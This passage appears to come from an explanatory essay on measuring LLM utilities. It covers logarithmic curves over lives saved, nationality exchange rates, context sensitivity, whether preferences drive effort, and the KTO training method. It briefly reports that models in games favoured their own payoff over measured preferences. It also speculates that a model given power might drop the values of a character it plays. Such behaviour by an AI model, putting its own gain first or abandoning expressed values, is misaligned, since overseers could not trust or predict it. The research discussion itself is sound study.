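where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1 and the averages are 1 apart, the model picks the better outcome 76 per cent of the time.

For outcomes that differed only in quantity, such as N lives saved in a given country, "Utility Engineering" fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b. The fit was often very close, and the paper left out cases where it wasn't. The curve has diminishing marginal value but no ceiling. An AI that maximised the expected value of such a curve would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000, although the gamble saves 505 on average.

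The logarithmic fit probably doesn't show this much. If a model always prefers saving more people, its choices establish only an order, which any rising curve would fit. The spacing comes from how often the model chooses inconsistently when it compares each number of lives with other outcomes. So the curve may describe how reliably the model tells two outcomes apart, rather than how much more it values one of them. Choices between gambles would help distinguish these two explanations. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models value a gamble at closer to the average utility of its outcomes, but their examples involve money and elections, not rescues of different sizes.

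Their most widely noticed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When the curves are flat, a slight preference for one group, or a small error in measuring it, can produce a large ratio like this. Suppose the curves for two nationalities have the same slope a, and saving a given number of people from one nationality scores d more than saving the same number from the other. The exchange rate is then e^(d/a). With d = 0.5, it is about 1.6 to 1 if a = 1, but about 12 to 1 if a = 0.2.

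Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed much the same when they changed the language, wording or labels of the options, or surrounded the question with code. In a more demanding test, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026, *LLMs Contain Multitudes*) had five models make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with the choices made when the question was asked on its own.

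The 50 outcomes kept roughly the same order across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the ratios between their utilities changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. The utility of a life relative to that of a large sum of money changed by a factor of about 1.9. The equivalent change in dollars could be much greater. If a model's utility for money were proportional to the amount raised to the power 0.2, raising utility by a factor of 1.9 would take about 25 times as much money.

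Rankings within the human-life category were among the least stable. But every outcome in that category was a single death averted or a single year of life added, in one of seven parts of the world. The study therefore undermines the idea of fixed exchange rates between lives, but it does not test whether the curve for larger numbers changes shape. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises a similar doubt about surveys of models' cultural values, whose results may partly reflect the survey's design.

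### Do these curves guide what models do?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first measured the preferences of seven models using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. Most outcomes were numbers of lives saved, for people of different nationalities or religions and for animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices.

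The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing which outcome a win would fund.

| What the researchers changed | How often the judges preferred the first version |
| --- | --- |
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
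| An explicit appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no stated cause | 40.5% |

The models could write better or worse, and they wrote worse for a harmful cause, so they weren't ignoring the prize. But they didn't write better for outcomes they preferred.

This is good evidence against treating the measured utilities as goals that drive everything a model does. It is weaker evidence about a model that has to allocate ambulances, because deciding whom to save resembles the original questions much more than writing an essay does. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations. Flat curves could therefore affect the advice models give even if they don't affect effort.

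Other comparisons of preferences and behaviour also give mixed results. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed less concerned about others and the environment when they played games than when researchers measured their preferences directly. In the games, they favoured their own payoff more than those preferences predicted. By contrast, in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose and found stable preferences, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. Those preferences concerned kinds of work, not quantities.

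The size of the stakes can also affect how models behave. An agent that values each unit equally would play a game the same way if every payoff were multiplied by the same number. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the scale of the payoffs changed how much models cooperated, and that the size of this effect varied with the model and the language of the prompt. A fixed utility curve for money wouldn't explain the differences between languages.

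### Imitation or objective?

A model's answers can be coherent without coming from its own objective. Mazeika and colleagues also told models to answer as particular politicians. The utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of a simulated Donald Trump. If a model can produce different sets of values on request, its usual answers might also express the values of a character it has learned to play. A flat curve could then be part of that character, because people in the training text talk that way.

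*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) used two invented currencies to study how models pick up people's biases. The prompts stated that the currencies were worth the same but that people treated them differently. In one study, the examples of people's choices gave no evidence of which currency people preferred. For instance, people "were found to prefer 28 Tanas over 26 Tenits", as anyone would when the currencies are equal in value. A model that favours Tanas after reading this is copying the form of a preference without a reason for it.

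Models may also have learned to respond to vivid suffering, which Yudkowsky blames for people's neglect of numbers. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would prevent harm, then added details such as terrified screams while keeping the number of people and the main outcomes the same. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule. On average, spelling out the good consequences affected the models more than emotional detail did, whereas emotional detail had the larger effect on people in a small survey. The experiment shows that vividness can sway models, but not that it makes them neglect numbers, because the number of victims never changed.

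A preference learner trained on a language model's answers learns the same flat curve whether the model has a goal of its own or is imitating a character. The difference matters more for predicting what the model itself would do with power, since it might drop a character's values in an unfamiliar situation.

Developers can also change the curve. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the majority from 73 to 91 per cent on questions not used in training. But the simulated citizens were language models answering the same kind of question. Matching them could replace one flat curve with another, and the agreement score does not measure whether either curve is right.

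### A training method with diminishing sensitivity built in

Some training methods use a flattening curve on purpose. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. In that theory, a gain of z from a reference point is worth z^0.88 to a typical person, and a loss of z is worth −2.25 × z^0.88, which reflects loss aversion. Each additional unit matters less as the gain or loss grows, but the total value has no limit in either direction.

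KTO applies a similar idea to a chatbot's answers. It needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable, and works as follows:

1. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give this answer than it was before this stage of training. If the answer has become 2.7 times as likely, r is about 1.
2. Compare r with a reference point z₀, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point on average.
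3. Give a desirable answer the value λ_D × s(β(r − z₀)) and an undesirable one the value λ_U × s(β(z₀ − r)), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of answer counts, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens.
4. Adjust the model to raise the total value.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original power law with the logistic function s because the power law made training numerically unstable. The change also gave the curve a ceiling and a floor. If β and λ_D are 1 and z₀ stays at 0, raising r from 0 to 1 increases the value of a desirable answer from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Training therefore does little to further raise the probability of an answer that the model has already learned to favour.

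This curve levels off as training makes an answer more likely, regardless of how many people the answer would save. If raters approved only of advice that counts every life equally, KTO would train a chatbot to give that advice, despite the ceiling in its formula. If raters instead approved of every plan that saved somebody, the labels would contain no information about how many people each plan would save, and removing the ceiling wouldn't restore it. Some methods try to correct such labels by giving biased feedback less weight, but KTO takes them as given.

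KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of answers, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that DPO and a common form of reinforcement learning belong to the same mathematical family as KTO, though the value functions in this family don't have to flatten for large gains. They measured answer quality, so their results don't show whether this kind of training changes how a model values large numbers of people.

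Later work has kept the approach. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *SLIME* (2026) describes how changing the two weights lets KTO handle far fewer desirable answers than undesirable ones. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) built human distortions of probability into KTO, DPO and a reinforcement-learning method. Their versions could learn as well from stored answers as the usual versions do from fresh ones, and ran up to six times faster. These distortions again apply to the probabilities of the model's possible answers, so a chatbot trained this way could still estimate the chance that a flood defence fails, and the number of people it protects, without distorting either.
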